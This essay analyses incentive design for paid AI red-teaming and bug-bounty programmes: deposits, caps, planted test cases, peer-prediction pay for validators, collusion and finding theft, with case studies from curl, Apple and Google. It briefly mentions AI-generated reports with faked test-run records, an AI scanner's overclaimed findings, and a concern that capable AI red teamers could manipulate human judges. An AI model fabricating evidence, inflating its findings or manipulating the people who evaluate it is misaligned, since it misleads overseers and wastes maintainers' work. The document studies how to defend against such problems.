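Before HackerOne let its clients set accuracy thresholds and rate limits, 54% of the reports it received were invalid. The share then fell to about 25%. Laszka and colleagues took both figures from HackerOne, which had an interest in showing that its measures worked, and they don't show how many valid reports the measures kept out. On a rival platform, Bugcrowd, 34.5% of reports to public programmes between January 2013 and June 2015 were invalid.

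HackerOne now calculates a person's accuracy score from the previous 365 days, according to its *Signal Requirements*. Anyone below a programme's threshold gets a few trial reports, shared across all the programmes whose thresholds they miss. Without these trial reports, someone with a bad record could never improve it.

A four-week programme is too short to build up such records. The 200 red teamers in the invented programme send 1,000 reports, an average of five each, and 170 of the reports are valid. If the organiser excluded everyone whose first five reports were all invalid, it would exclude 77% of those who send only guesses with a 5% chance of being valid, but also 39% of those whose reports are valid at the average rate of 17%. It would do better to use records from earlier competitions, if it has them, and give newcomers a few trial reports.

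A threshold can also discourage red teamers from reporting serious failures. One whose record is just above the minimum has reason to submit another easy failure that is certain to count, and to withhold a serious one that might be judged invalid.

### What happened when curl stopped paying

curl is an open-source tool for transferring data over the internet, and phones, cars and televisions all use it. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty on HackerOne, paying from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Six years later its founder, Daniel Stenberg, posting as bagder, counted 520 reports. Of these, 78 (15%) were confirmed vulnerabilities and another 104 were ordinary bugs. He had marked only 11 as "AI slop".

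The curl project received 181 reports in 2025, roughly as many as in the previous two years combined, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026). The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from above 15% to below 5%. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes one report about a function that didn't exist in curl, which included a detailed, faked record of a test run.

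Stenberg tried milder remedies first. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026 he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that rewards would stop at the end of the month. By then the bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each.

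The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially" within a month, but he couldn't tell how much of this was due to the move. GitHub lacked features the team needed, so on 1 March curl returned to HackerOne without bringing back the rewards.

The reports that followed were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg put the share of confirmed reports at 15–16%, so a maintainer had to read six or seven reports to find a real vulnerability, instead of more than twenty. Report volume was about twice that of 2025, and almost every report now involved AI.

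Ending payments may not be what rid curl of junk reports. When a reader asked Stenberg what the project had changed, he replied as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In an informal poll, more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend, which curl's decision to stop paying can't explain in their case.

Comparisons with other projects also show that money only partly explains surges in invalid reports. Ruby, Node and Rails were also paying for reports, but HackerOne's figures show no similar surge there in the year before curl's bounty ended. An audience member at Stenberg's talk in February 2026 said that their project had seen a 600% increase in such reports despite never offering a bounty.

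Better tools don't fully explain the improvement in curl's reports either. In March 2026, the month of that improvement, Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled within three weeks, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. People who reported to Bugcrowd's clients could presumably use the same tools, but many of them could also earn money. This fits the idea that rewards attract careless reports, though the two groups of reporters may have differed in other ways. A more reliable test would have similar projects drop their rewards at different, randomly chosen times.

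People and companies can overclaim even when no reward is on offer. In November 2026 a free scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Three weren't bugs, and one mistook correct behaviour for a flaw and presented the flaw as the fix. By a strict count 89% of the reports were invalid, but 41 of the 45 pointed to something worth fixing. The project had also become stricter by then about what it called a vulnerability, so this result isn't fully comparable with the earlier ones. An organiser of AI tests could use a similar middle category for failures that are real but fall short of the success criterion, so that it doesn't treat the people who find them like people who submit fakes.

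Better reports did not reduce the work either. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that he spent almost all his days on them. Since 26 October the project has handled all but the most serious reports in public, partly in the hope that outsiders will help, as he explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*.

Ending rewards is a drastic remedy, because money also attracts skilled people. When Google raised its bounties in July 2024, veterans shifted their attention to its program and new top researchers joined, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). A company that wants strangers to spend four weeks testing its chatbot probably can't count on goodwill the way curl could, since almost everyone uses curl.

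### Caps and pauses at Apple and Google

In June 2026, Apple capped how many reports each researcher could have open at once but kept its rewards. The cap became public in August. 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* quotes Apple as saying that researchers can easily ask for a higher limit, and also mentions a 30-day cool-off period.

The cap soon blocked a valid report. Bynario, a start-up with seven employees, had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 possible flaws in Apple's macOS in three weeks. It had sent Apple eight reports in 2025 and only five in 2026 when it reached the limit, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026) reports that one of the flaws Bynario couldn't submit could give an attacker access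 to protected data. Apple contacted the company after the *Financial Times* took up the case, and later credited its founder in a security update. Researchers whose cases get no press coverage may have to wait longer.

Apple has a separate penalty for people who repeatedly send ineligible reports, including unvalidated AI findings. Its bounty guidelines allow it to stop processing a person's reports for 180 days, and to remove them permanently after more than two such pauses. During a pause, Apple will still look at a report that demonstrates the problem by capturing a "Target Flag", a code placed in a protected part of its software so that researchers can prove they got in. The researcher must also show how they got in, and brute-force attacks on the flags don't count.

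Organisers of AI tests could use flags too. If they put an invented customer with a unique code into the shop assistant's database, a text search can show whether the assistant has revealed that customer's record. For the refund criterion, they can check the payment log. The basic facts in reports with such evidence take almost no effort to check, so organisers can exempt these reports from any limit.

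In March 2026, Google began demanding better proof from people reporting flaws to its bounty programme for open-source software. It had received a surge of AI-generated reports, some with invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger the flaw. Others described real mistakes in code that never runs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google also stopped paying for some minor flaws. These changes weren't enough, and on 1 October it suspended the part of the programme that covers flaws in the software itself. In the announcement quoted by Markovic, Google blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It still welcomes reports on weaknesses in the supply chain and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

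A pause stops valid reports as well as invalid ones. Google could send researchers to its other bounties, but the organiser of a four-week test has no other programme to offer them. A 30-day cool-off would also last longer than the test.

A cap on each person's open reports suits the hypothetical programme better than a cap on their total reports. If each of the 200 red teamers could have five open reports, the queue would never exceed 1,000 reports, which would cost $15,000 to check. A limit of five reports in total would hurt the best red teamers most. If 30 people made 80% of the 170 findings, each would need four or five valid reports, leaving room for at most one invalid report.

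### A refundable deposit

An organiser can also charge for mistakes directly. Each red teamer pays a deposit *d* with every report, gets it back if the report is valid and loses it if not. If *p* is the chance that the report is valid, sending it earns on average

500*p* − (1 − *p*)*d* dollars.

For a 5% guess this is 25 − 0.95*d*, which is negative once the deposit exceeds $26.32.

| Deposit | Average result of a 5% guess | Chance of being valid at which a report breaks even |
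|---|---|---|
| None | +$25.00 | 0% |
| $15 | +$10.75 | 2.9% |
| $30 | −$3.50 | 5.7% |
| $50 | −$22.50 | 9.1% |
| $100 | −$70.00 | 16.7% |

A $15 deposit wouldn't deter the guess, but it would pay for the wasted check, so the organiser would lose no money on invalid reports. The validators would still lose time, and if their time is scarce, the deposit has to be higher.

The deposit works like the deduction in the 2016 model, and it also gives people a reason to check their own work. Suppose a red teamer can find out whether a report is valid by spending half an hour on reruns, which costs $12.50 at $25 an hour. Without a deposit, checking only loses them money. With a $30 deposit, checking is worthwhile for any report they are less than 58% sure is valid. A 5% guess earns $12.50 on average if they check it first and submit it only if it holds up, but loses $3.50 on average if they submit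 it unchecked. A deposit of just over $13 would be enough to make checking this guess better than submitting it unchecked. The $26 threshold applies to reports that the sender can't check and to fakes, which the sender already knows are false.

The idea of charging reporters goes back to at least 2002, when the security researcher Stuart Schechter proposed that testers pay the cost of processing their reports. Laszka and colleagues say that nobody did this because it would keep many people from submitting. Stenberg rejected an entrance fee for curl because it would keep out some people with real findings, international payments are complicated, and disputes and refunds would create more work for the maintainers. He added that curl might have to resort to a fee later.

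The size of a fee or deposit matters as much as whether there is one. A reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 per report and paying $20 for each accepted one. If 15% of reports were accepted, as is usual at curl, the average reporter would lose $7 per report, and only people who were right more than half the time would come out ahead. With a $500 bounty and a $30 deposit that is refunded for valid reports, someone who is right 15% of the time still makes about $50 per report, before counting their time. But they need the cash up front, and ten open reports would tie up $300, which is a large sum for a student in a poor country, though not for a security firm.

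The deposit rule needs an exception for failures that rarely recur. Brown and Jaycox write that when Google's staff can't reproduce a failure, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure happens only once in a hundred tries. An honest red teamer could then lose $30 for reporting a rare failure. The organiser should therefore refund the deposit, without a reward, whenever its own log shows that the failure happened at least once. It should keep the deposit only when the log contradicts the report or the behaviour is on a published list of things that don't count.

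The organiser also shouldn't profit from rejections. If it kept the deposits, rejecting a valid finding would save it $500 and earn it another $30. It could put lost deposits into the pool for the red teamers' rewards instead.

The invented programme could deduct $30 for each invalid report from the $100 that it guarantees to everyone who documents a few hours of testing, so it wouldn't have to collect any money. After three invalid reports, a red teamer could submit only reports that the organiser's log supports. Opening new accounts wouldn't help a cheat much, because each account would need documented work and a verified identity to earn the guarantee.

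If participants kept submitting five reports each, with 17% of them valid as before, though, the average participant would lose $90 of the guaranteed $100. The deduction is fair only if red teamers can find out whether a report will pass before they submit it. So the organiser has to let them rerun their own attacks and see their own session logs first.

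## Paying validators to check carefully and report truthfully

A deposit deters invalid reports only if validators check them. In the invented programme, a validator receives $15 for each check. If a careful check takes about $15 worth of time and effort, a validator roughly breaks even by doing one but keeps the whole fee as profit by guessing. A higher fee wouldn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess would earn the higher fee too.

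The organiser could instead pay validators for each error they find. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, point out that this works only if validators expect to find errors, because otherwise they won't look.

### The verifier's dilemma

The name comes from cryptocurrencies. On the Ethereum network, miners compete to add transactions to a shared ledger, and the winner of each round earns a reward. Miners must also check each other's transactions, but they aren't paid for this. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena et al., 2016) notes that miners who skip slow checks gain an advantage in the competition, so false entries can stay in the ledger.

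Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) point out in *It Takes Two* that penalties effective enough to stop all cheating also remove validators' reason to check, because there is nothing left to find. They prove that no payment rule can keep everyone honest all the time if verdicts are yes or no, honest work always passes, and checking has a cost.

In theory, people will then cheat some of the time and check some of the time. In *opML*, Conway, So and colleagues (2024) calculate how often. In their system, a submitter runs an AI model for a customer and posts the result, which validators can challenge. Running the model costs *C*, both for an honest submitter and for a validator checking the result. A submitter who cheats gains *B* if nobody catches it and loses a stake *S* if a validator catches it. The validator earns *R* for catching a cheat and loses *L* for missing one.

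| | Submitter cheats | Submitter is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Validator checks | Validator *R* − *C*, submitter −*S* | Validator −*C*, submitter −*C* |
| Validator doesn't check | Validator −*L*, submitter *B* | Validator 0, submitter −*C* |

Let *p*<sub>c</sub> be the chance that the submitter cheats. Checking then earns the validator *p*<sub>c</sub>*R* − *C* on average, and not checking earns −*p*<sub>c</sub>*L*. If checking earned more, the validator would always check and the submitter would stop cheating. If it earned less, the validator would never check and the submitter would always cheat. The game settles only where the two are equal, which gives

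*p*<sub>c</sub> = *C* / (*R* + *L*).

The submitter must likewise be indifferent between cheating and honest work. If *p*<sub>v</sub> is the chance that the validator checks, then −*p*<sub>v</sub>*S* + (1 − *p*<sub>v</sub>)*B* = −*C*, so

*p*<sub>v</sub> = (*B* + *C*) / (*B* + *S*).

(The theorem in the paper has *R* + *S* in this denominator, but its proof gives *B* + *S*.)

Suppose the invented programme pays validators $100 for catching a fake and charges them $50 for letting one through. If a check costs $15, *p*<sub>c</sub> is 15/150, so one report in ten is a fake. For red teamers, an honest finding earns $500 but takes $500 worth of work, so it yields no profit, while an accepted fake earns $500 and a rejected one loses the $30 deposit. Validators then check 500/530 of reports, or 94%. If the organiser raises the deposit to $100, validators check only 83%, and the share of fakes stays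 at 10%. In this model, heavier penalties for red teamers only make validators check less, so to reduce cheating the organiser has to change what validators gain from checking. Doubling both the validators' reward and their penalty would cut fakes to 5%, but no finite amounts would cut them to zero.

The best guess for a validator who doesn't check also depends on which answer is usually right. In a computation network nearly all results are correct, so a lazy validator answers "correct" and lets errors through. When a bug bounty queue is flooded with mostly invalid reports, as curl's was in 2025, a lazy validator answers "invalid" instead.

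Lazy rejection drives away people with real findings, though it doesn't encourage fakes, since those earn nothing either. The share of junk then rises, so rejecting everything becomes an even safer guess. The organiser may be slow to notice, because it saves $500 each time a validator rejects a real finding.

### Planted cases

The charge for letting a fake through works only if somebody finds out. An organiser can ensure that by planting cases with known verdicts. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) work out how many such cases the organiser needs. Their main example is a class where students grade each other's essays and teaching assistants regrade some of them.

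If a share *p* of cases has a known verdict, checking costs *c*, and a careful validator earns *D* more on a known case than a lazy one, then checking pays when

*pD* > *c*.

If checking a case costs $15 and *D* is $150, the organiser needs to plant just over 10% of the cases. But *D* is the gain over the best lazy strategy, which will be right on some planted cases by luck, so *D* is smaller than the difference in pay between a right and a wrong verdict on a planted case. The table assumes that this difference is $150 and that lazy validators always answer "invalid".

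| Planted cases | Careful validator is right | Lazy validator is right | Average gain from checking | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All valid | 100% | 0% | $150 | 10% |
| Half valid | 100% | 50% | $75 | 20% |
| Half valid | 90% | 50% | $60 | 25% |
| 10% valid | 90% | 90% | $0 | No share is enough |
| All invalid | 90% | 100% | −$15 | No share is enough |

If the organiser planted only valid cases, which looks like the cheapest option, validators who found out would approve everything. If it planted a typical sample of a queue in which 10% of reports are valid, a validator who rejected everything would be right 90% of the time, and a careful validator with 90% accuracy would do no better. The organiser therefore has to plant valid and invalid cases in roughly equal numbers. With validators who are right 90% of the time, raising the pay difference to $375 brings the share of cases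 it has to plant back down to 10%.

Planted cases must also look real, or validators will check only those. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for verifying the output of language models, sends test cases and live work through the same interface in the same format. Planted cases are harder to disguise from human validators, who may recognise an old finding or notice that a report is too tidy. Genuine reports on which several experts have already agreed are a good source of planted cases. To make an invalid version of a valid report, the organiser could change one decisive fact, and would have to change the log to match. For example, if the criterion requires an unauthorised refund of more than $50, the organiser could lower the refund from $80 to $45.

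Rechecking real reports at random avoids the need for disguise, since nobody can tell in advance which verdicts a trusted reviewer will check. But most of the sampled reports will be invalid, so a validator paid only for agreeing with the reviewer could do well by calling every report invalid. Gao and colleagues instead take the validator's agreement with the reviewer on the same report and subtract the agreement between the validator's verdict on one report and the reviewer's verdict on another. Under this payment, a validator who always gives the same answer earns nothing on average. They mention that an earlier system, which rewarded students for matching trusted grades, worked well in a large class over three years.

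Both methods cost money. For planted cases to make up 25% of the queue, the invented programme would have to add 333 of them to its 1,000 reports. The extra checks would cost $5,000, not counting the cost of writing the cases. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, reject using known answers as too wasteful at the scale that good incentives require, but they had large online crowds in mind. The invented programme has 12 validators, and $5,000 is the price of ten findings, which seems reasonable if the planted cases protect the other 160.

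A cheaper test is to ask validators for something they would know only if they had done the work. The *opML* system does this with an attention challenge. The submitter at first keeps the result secret, and a formula uses the result and each validator's identity to determine who must respond. Validators who haven't run the model can't tell whether they must respond, and they pay a penalty *G* if they fail to respond when required. If the chance of having to respond is *p*<sub>t</sub>, checking is worth its cost *C* when *p*<sub>t</sub>*G* > *C*, the same condition as for planted cases.

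In red teaming, the organiser could ask the validator how many of ten reruns produced the forbidden payment and check the answer against its own session log. A match would prove that the validator ran the attack, but not that they thought about the result.

### Deliberate errors in Truebit

Teutsch and Reitwießner built planted cases into Truebit, their system for outsourcing computation. A "solver" does a computation for a fee, and anyone who puts down a deposit can check it. The solver first commits to two answers, one correct and one wrong, by publishing a hash of each. A hash is a short code calculated from a message. Nobody can work out the message from the code, but anyone who later sees the message can check that it matches. A random draw then determines which answer the solver must submit, and only the solver sees the result.

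In about one in a thousand tasks, chosen at random, the solver must submit a wrong answer. Validators who challenge that answer win a jackpot. Customers fund the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 5 to 50 times the cost of the task.

By the formula for planted cases, planting errors in one task in a thousand requires a jackpot of a thousand times the cost of a check, or $15,000 for a $15 check. This can work for a network that handles tasks all year, but with only 1,000 reports there is a 37% chance that none contains a planted error. Planting 100 cases among them, worth $150 each, gives the same average incentive and depends much less on luck. Truebit plants only errors, which suits a system where lazy validators approve everything, but a flooded bounty queue mainly needs planted valid reports.

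If several validators challenge the same forced error, the total jackpot halves with each additional challenger. Opening a second account therefore never earns a validator more, just as with a factor of 0.5 for duplicate findings. But the rule also allows sabotage, because someone who finds a forced error can challenge it a hundred times and wipe out the jackpot for everyone. If honest validators then give up, the saboteur can get a false result accepted. To counter this, the designers propose that validators choose tasks at random. With an average of five validators per task, the chance that all of them miss a given false result is below 1%.

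*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) replaces TrueBit's forced errors and jackpots because validators in the original design could be tempted not to check. It gives the same task to several solvers and requires an answer from each. An organiser of red teaming could likewise give each report to two validators.

### Paying for agreement

When two validators judge the same report, the organiser can use peer prediction, which bases their pay on how their verdicts compare when nobody knows the right verdict. The simplest rule pays both whenever they agree, but it can pay validators more for not checking than for checking carefully. Suppose careful validators are right 90% of the time, on valid and invalid reports alike, with independent errors. Two of them are both right on 81% of reports and both wrong on 1%, so they are paid for 82% of reports, while two validators who reject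 everything are paid for all of them.

Dasgupta and Ghosh corrected this by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. A careful validator calls 18% of reports valid: half of these are real findings and half are mistakes. On two different reports, two careful validators would give the same verdict with probability

0.18² + 0.82² ≈ 70.5%.

If the organiser pays validators when their verdicts on the same report agree, and deducts the same amount when their verdicts on different reports agree, careful validators earn on average about 11.5% of that amount, the difference between their two agreement rates. Two validators who reject everything agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. The organiser would have to set the amount at about $130 to cover a $15 check.

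More generally, if a share *v* of reports is valid and validators are right with probability *a*, the difference is 2*v*(1 − *v*)(2*a* − 1)². It shrinks quickly when almost all reports have the same verdict:

| Share of valid reports | Agreement on the same report | Agreement across reports | Difference | Amount that covers a $15 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 80.7% | 1.3 points | $1,184 |
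| 10% | 82% | 70.5% | 11.5 points | $130 |
| 30% | 82% | 55.1% | 26.9 points | $56 |
| 50% | 82% | 50.0% | 32.0 points | $47 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh show that everyone earns more when all participants make full effort and report honestly than in any other equilibrium of their scheme. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to more than two possible verdicts, which an organiser would need for ratings such as minor, typical and severe.

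The rule has practical drawbacks. A careful validator whose partner rejects everything agrees with that partner 82% of the time on shared reports and 82% of the time across different reports, so earns nothing. If a quarter of the validators are lazy, the $130 has to rise to about $174 before careful work covers its cost. Pay is also erratic. If two validators judged each of the 1,000 reports, each of the 12 validators would give about 167 verdicts and earn about $2,500, but about a third of them would end up more than $650 above or below that by luck alone. Checking every report twice also costs another $15,000, as much as paying for 30 findings.

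*It Takes Two* combines peer prediction with planted cases. As the table shows, when only 1% of reports are valid, agreement between validators is almost no evidence of effort, but planting valid cases can raise that share to 30%. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, the system plants detectable "flags" at a known rate. Each validator reports that the work is honest, contains a particular flag, or is dishonest, and is paid according to how this report compares with those of other validators.

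The payments come from linear programming, a method for choosing numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities. The inequalities require that a validator who checks and tells the truth earns more than the cost of checking, and that one who guesses or misreports loses money on average. With more than two validators, each receives the average payment over all pairings.

The scheme never grades anyone against the right answer, which suits a blockchain where nobody trusts a central grader. But an organiser who plants cases can grade those directly. The guarantee assumes that nearly all the other validators are honest, and the main theorem assumes that a careful validator never mistakes honest work for cheating, though careful people do make similar mistakes when they judge harm.

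In *SEDULity* (2025), another blockchain design, the party that did the work reveals the flags after all validators have reported, and anyone who found the right one gets an extra reward. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to score and train language models. An answer scores higher if it helps an expert model predict another participant's answer. This works on free text, so it might also suit validators' written reasons.

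### How validators can agree without checking

Peer prediction pays for any information that validators share, even if the organiser wants something else. Suppose half of the reports are longer than a page, and validators call every long report valid and every short one invalid. Two validators' verdicts then match 100% of the time on the same report and 50% of the time on different reports. This 50-point difference earns them more than four times as much as careful work, for almost no effort.

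Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. For any peer-prediction rule that doesn't require the organiser to know in advance how honest verdicts relate to each other, there are situations in which every validator earns more by coordinating on something irrelevant that takes little effort to check. Even if the organiser adds planted cases, all the rules they examined need at least as many trusted verdicts as paying a flat fee for every unplanted case. With a flat fee, the organiser only has to make checking worthwhile for each validator individually, whereas with peer prediction it has to draw validators away from a shortcut that is rewarded as long as everyone else takes it. The comparison counts only trusted verdicts and treats pay as free, as it is when the reward is grades or points. An organiser with a fixed budget has to consider both.

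People do find these shortcuts. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues) describes an online game with more than 3,000 players. Each player received one of two candies and told a clown which one it was. Most played repeatedly in groups of three or four, and the clown paid them by peer prediction, based on how their claims compared. Under one payment rule, honest players would average $0.91 a round, while a group that always claimed the same candy would get $1.20 or $1.50. When coordinating like this paid more than honesty, most players did it. When it paid less or wasn't stable, players did it less but still didn't become honest. Most players told the truth when they weren't paid by peer prediction.

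The experiment tested an older rule than the one that subtracts expected agreement. Telling the truth also took no effort, so the payments didn't have to overcome laziness, and the instructions made clear that false claims were acceptable. Professional validators may behave better, but an organiser shouldn't assume they will settle on honesty just because the theory allows it.

The most tempting shortcut for validators today is to submit a language model's verdicts as their own. If two validators use the same model and it labels 18% of reports valid, their verdicts match on 100% of shared reports and 70.5% of the time on different ones. At $130 times the difference between those rates, they earn about $38 a report, compared with $15 for careful work.

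Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a fix in which the organiser runs a model on the reports and compares validators only across reports that the model labelled the same way. Within such a group, validators who copy that model always give the same answer, so they earn nothing. Careful validators still earn money because they notice when the model is wrong. If the model is also right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of theirs, their difference falls from 11.5 to about 7 points, so the organiser has to raise the $130 to about $214.

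The researchers tested this on human judgments of toxic comments and of pairs of AI answers. They replaced some labellers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer. On the pairs of AI answers, the new score ranked a random human above a random cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the ordinary version. On hateful comments, the rate rose only from 84% to 85%. Some humans scored below the average cheater, so a low score justifies rechecking someone's verdicts but not dismissing them.

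The fix works best if the organiser uses the same model as the cheaters, and it can miss people who mix a model's answers with their own judgment. Zhang and colleagues say that catching every such strategy may require many verified answers. The models they tested are also old. If a current model judges as well as the validators do, the organiser may no longer need to stop validators from copying it, but also has no reason to pay twelve people for answers from one model.

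Validators can share an error without anyone cheating. If all 12 are programmers, they may all approve the same bad medical advice and collect full pay for agreeing. Planted cases would expose the error if physicians had decided the correct verdicts. For a small panel, planted cases are therefore the better basis for pay, and comparing validators' verdicts can show where to recheck.

### Sealed verdicts and appeals

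A validator who can see a colleague's verdict can copy it without using a model. A commit–reveal scheme prevents this by keeping verdicts sealed until a deadline. Each validator first publishes a hash of their verdict combined with a secret random string. After the deadline, they all reveal their verdicts and strings together. Without the random string, anyone could compute the hashes of "valid" and "invalid" and see which one a colleague had published.

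Truebit uses the same method to hide challenges. Validators commit to an even number if they challenge a result, and may commit to an odd number if they don't, so nobody can win a share of a jackpot by following someone else's challenge.

The hash protects validators against an organiser who might change a verdict later. If everyone trusts the organiser, a form that hides other people's verdicts works as well. Neither method stops two validators from phoning each other or consulting the same model.

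Appeals provide a further check. In *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025), a person who settles a dispute puts up a bond and risks losing it if someone challenges the ruling. The design assumes that, whenever a result is wrong, somebody can prove it at a reasonable cost.

Red teamers appeal only against rejections, so appeals don't catch wrongly accepted reports. This gap is serious in a computation network but less so in a flooded queue, where a lazy validator would reject reports. Suppose that 10% of reports are valid and that half of the people with wrongly rejected findings appeal and win. A validator who rejects everything would then lose an appeal on 5% of reports, and a careful one on 0.5%. A penalty above $333 for each lost appeal would make a $15 check worthwhile. To deter hopeless appeals, the organiser could ask for another refundable deposit.

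Such a penalty would also push validators towards approving doubtful reports, so the organiser has to recheck some approvals as well and apply a similar penalty for mistakes.

### When careful validators disagree

All these methods treat a deviating verdict as a sign of laziness, but reviewers in Anthropic's exercise often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, even though they had no reason to cheat. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that each case has a right answer which careful people usually see. They note that an honest person may well be in the minority when a case has no such answer.

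Paying validators to agree with each other can discourage them from reporting problems that most others would miss. Suppose a validator who is a nurse sees that a chatbot's advice on a dose is dangerous, but expects only 30% of the other validators to notice. If the organiser pays for simple agreement, the nurse can expect to earn more than twice as much by calling the advice harmless as by telling the truth.

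Subtracting expected agreement from the score helps here. If validators call 18% of all reports valid but 30% of the nurse's colleagues would call this one valid, a truthful "valid" earns 30 − 18 = 12 points, while "invalid" loses 12. The nurse gains from honesty because more colleagues than usual will agree. But if only 10% of them would notice the danger, the truthful answer loses 8 points and conforming earns 8, so the rule discourages validators from confirming dangers that almost nobody else can see.

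An organiser can avoid much of this by asking validators for separate verdicts on what happened and how harmful it was. Whether the assistant paid out $80 without approval has a right answer, so it is fair to use planted cases and penalties. How harmful a paragraph is may not have a right answer, so the organiser should pay a flat fee for that verdict and record how the votes split. If three out of ten validators consider a report dangerous, a specialist should review it, and averaging the votes would hide that need. Planted cases about harm should include only reports on which experts agreed, so that validators aren't fined for an honest opinion.

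The organiser could also ask validators to predict how many colleagues will agree with them. Some peer-prediction rules already collect such forecasts. A nurse who writes "dangerous, but most people will miss it" gives the organiser a reason to look again that a minority vote alone would not.

### Aurelius and the manipulation of human judges

Aurelius, a project that presented its first whitepaper on the forum LessWrong, proposed paying independent participants for red teaming and validation. Red teamers, called miners, would look for prompts that make a language model misbehave and submit each prompt with the model's response and scores from automated tools. According to Aurelius' *Protocol Architecture*, validators would rerun each prompt on the same model, verify the scores and decide whether the failure was reproducible and meaningful. A body called the Tribunate would write the scoring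 rules and distribute the rewards.

Aurelius' *Frequently Asked Questions* lists four measures of a validator's quality: agreement with other validators, performance on planted "control" cases with known answers, consistent use of the scoring rules, and participation. Validators who did well would gain influence as well as money. Because of the control cases, the design doesn't depend on agreement alone. But the project describes disagreement as expected and useful, which fits badly with rewarding agreement. If influence grows with agreement, a majority that shares a blind spot would become harder to correct over time.

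A commenter on LessWrong objected that red teamers who become good enough at breaking models, especially if they aren't human, might also be able to break the people who judge them. The commenter asked how those people could keep giving honest feedback without losing their stake. The founder replied that miners and validators weren't playing a zero-sum game, since validators would reward whatever met the criteria, and that miners would mostly be fighting the models. This doesn't answer the objection, because a miner whose income depends on a validator's verdict gains from misleading the validator, even if the validator loses nothing.

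Aurelius's newer whitepaper is about evolving environments for many interacting AI agents instead of paid red teaming, but the objection applies to any programme with human judges, even if the red teamers aren't superhuman. A confident report with a plausible technical explanation can already persuade a tired validator who has 20 more to read that day. The organiser can reduce the risk by limiting reports to the input, the log and the criterion that the red teamer says was met, and by having validators record their own rerun before they read any explanation. The organiser should also attach very persuasive explanations to some of the planted invalid cases, to see which validators are misled by them.

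## Preventing collusion and conflicts of interest

A validator may approve a fake finding because the report is persuasive or because the validator is colluding with the red teamer. Suppose a red teamer and a validator in the invented programme agree to split the rewards for fake findings. If the red teamer can choose who checks the report, every fake earns the pair $500.

If the organiser assigns validators at random, the accomplice gets only one report in 12. Assume that honest validators reject every fake, and that each rejection costs the red teamer a $30 deposit. A fake then earns the pair an average of

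500 × 1/12 − 30 × 11/12 ≈ $14.

Random assignment alone therefore doesn't quite stop collusion. A deposit of more than $45 would, but it would also cost honest people more when they make mistakes. A better defence is to have a second validator, also randomly chosen, confirm every approval. A lone accomplice then can't get a fake approved. Even with two accomplices among the 12 validators, the chance that both get the same report is 1 in 66, and the group loses about $22 per fake. Confirming 170 approvals costs $2,550, the price of about five findings. The organiser should mix the second checks with the first ones so validators can't tell them apart.

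A colluding red teamer and validator have even more to gain by exaggerating real findings. If minor failures pay $200 and severe ones $2,000, a validator who rates a minor failure as severe adds $1,800 to the reward. The report is valid, so the red teamer doesn't risk the deposit. With a single validator picked at random, the pair still gains an average of $150 per attempt. The second validator should therefore also rate the severity, without seeing the first rating.

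Random assignment works less well when reports need specialists. If only three validators can judge medical advice and one of them is corrupt, that person will get about a third of the medical reports. The organiser may have to pay an outside physician for a second check.

Hiding the names of red teamers and validators from each other prevents favouritism and grudges, though the organiser then has to pass on any questions. It does little against planned fraud, because a red teamer and a validator can agree on an odd phrase to mark the red teamer's reports. A trustworthy log is a stronger defence where it applies, because neither of them can add a payment to it.

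### Validators who steal findings

A validator can also reject a red teamer's valid finding and pass it to a friend, who submits it and collects the $500.

Timestamps prevent the simplest version of this theft. The organiser records when each report arrives and gives priority to the earliest one, even if a validator rejected it at first. Gray Swan's 2025 competition had a similar rule for successful appeals. If red teamers don't trust the organiser's clock, they can publish a hash of the report before sending it. The hash has to cover the exact input and the session number. Otherwise people could register hundreds of vague claims and later say that one described somebody else's finding.

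A timestamp helps only if someone notices the theft. The organiser should use a program to compare each accepted report with all the rejected ones, which it can do at low cost, and have a person check close matches. Red teamers also need to be able to appeal to someone with no ties to the validators. If they appealed against 80 of the 830 rejections and an outside expert charged $50 a case, appeals would cost $4,000, as much as eight findings.

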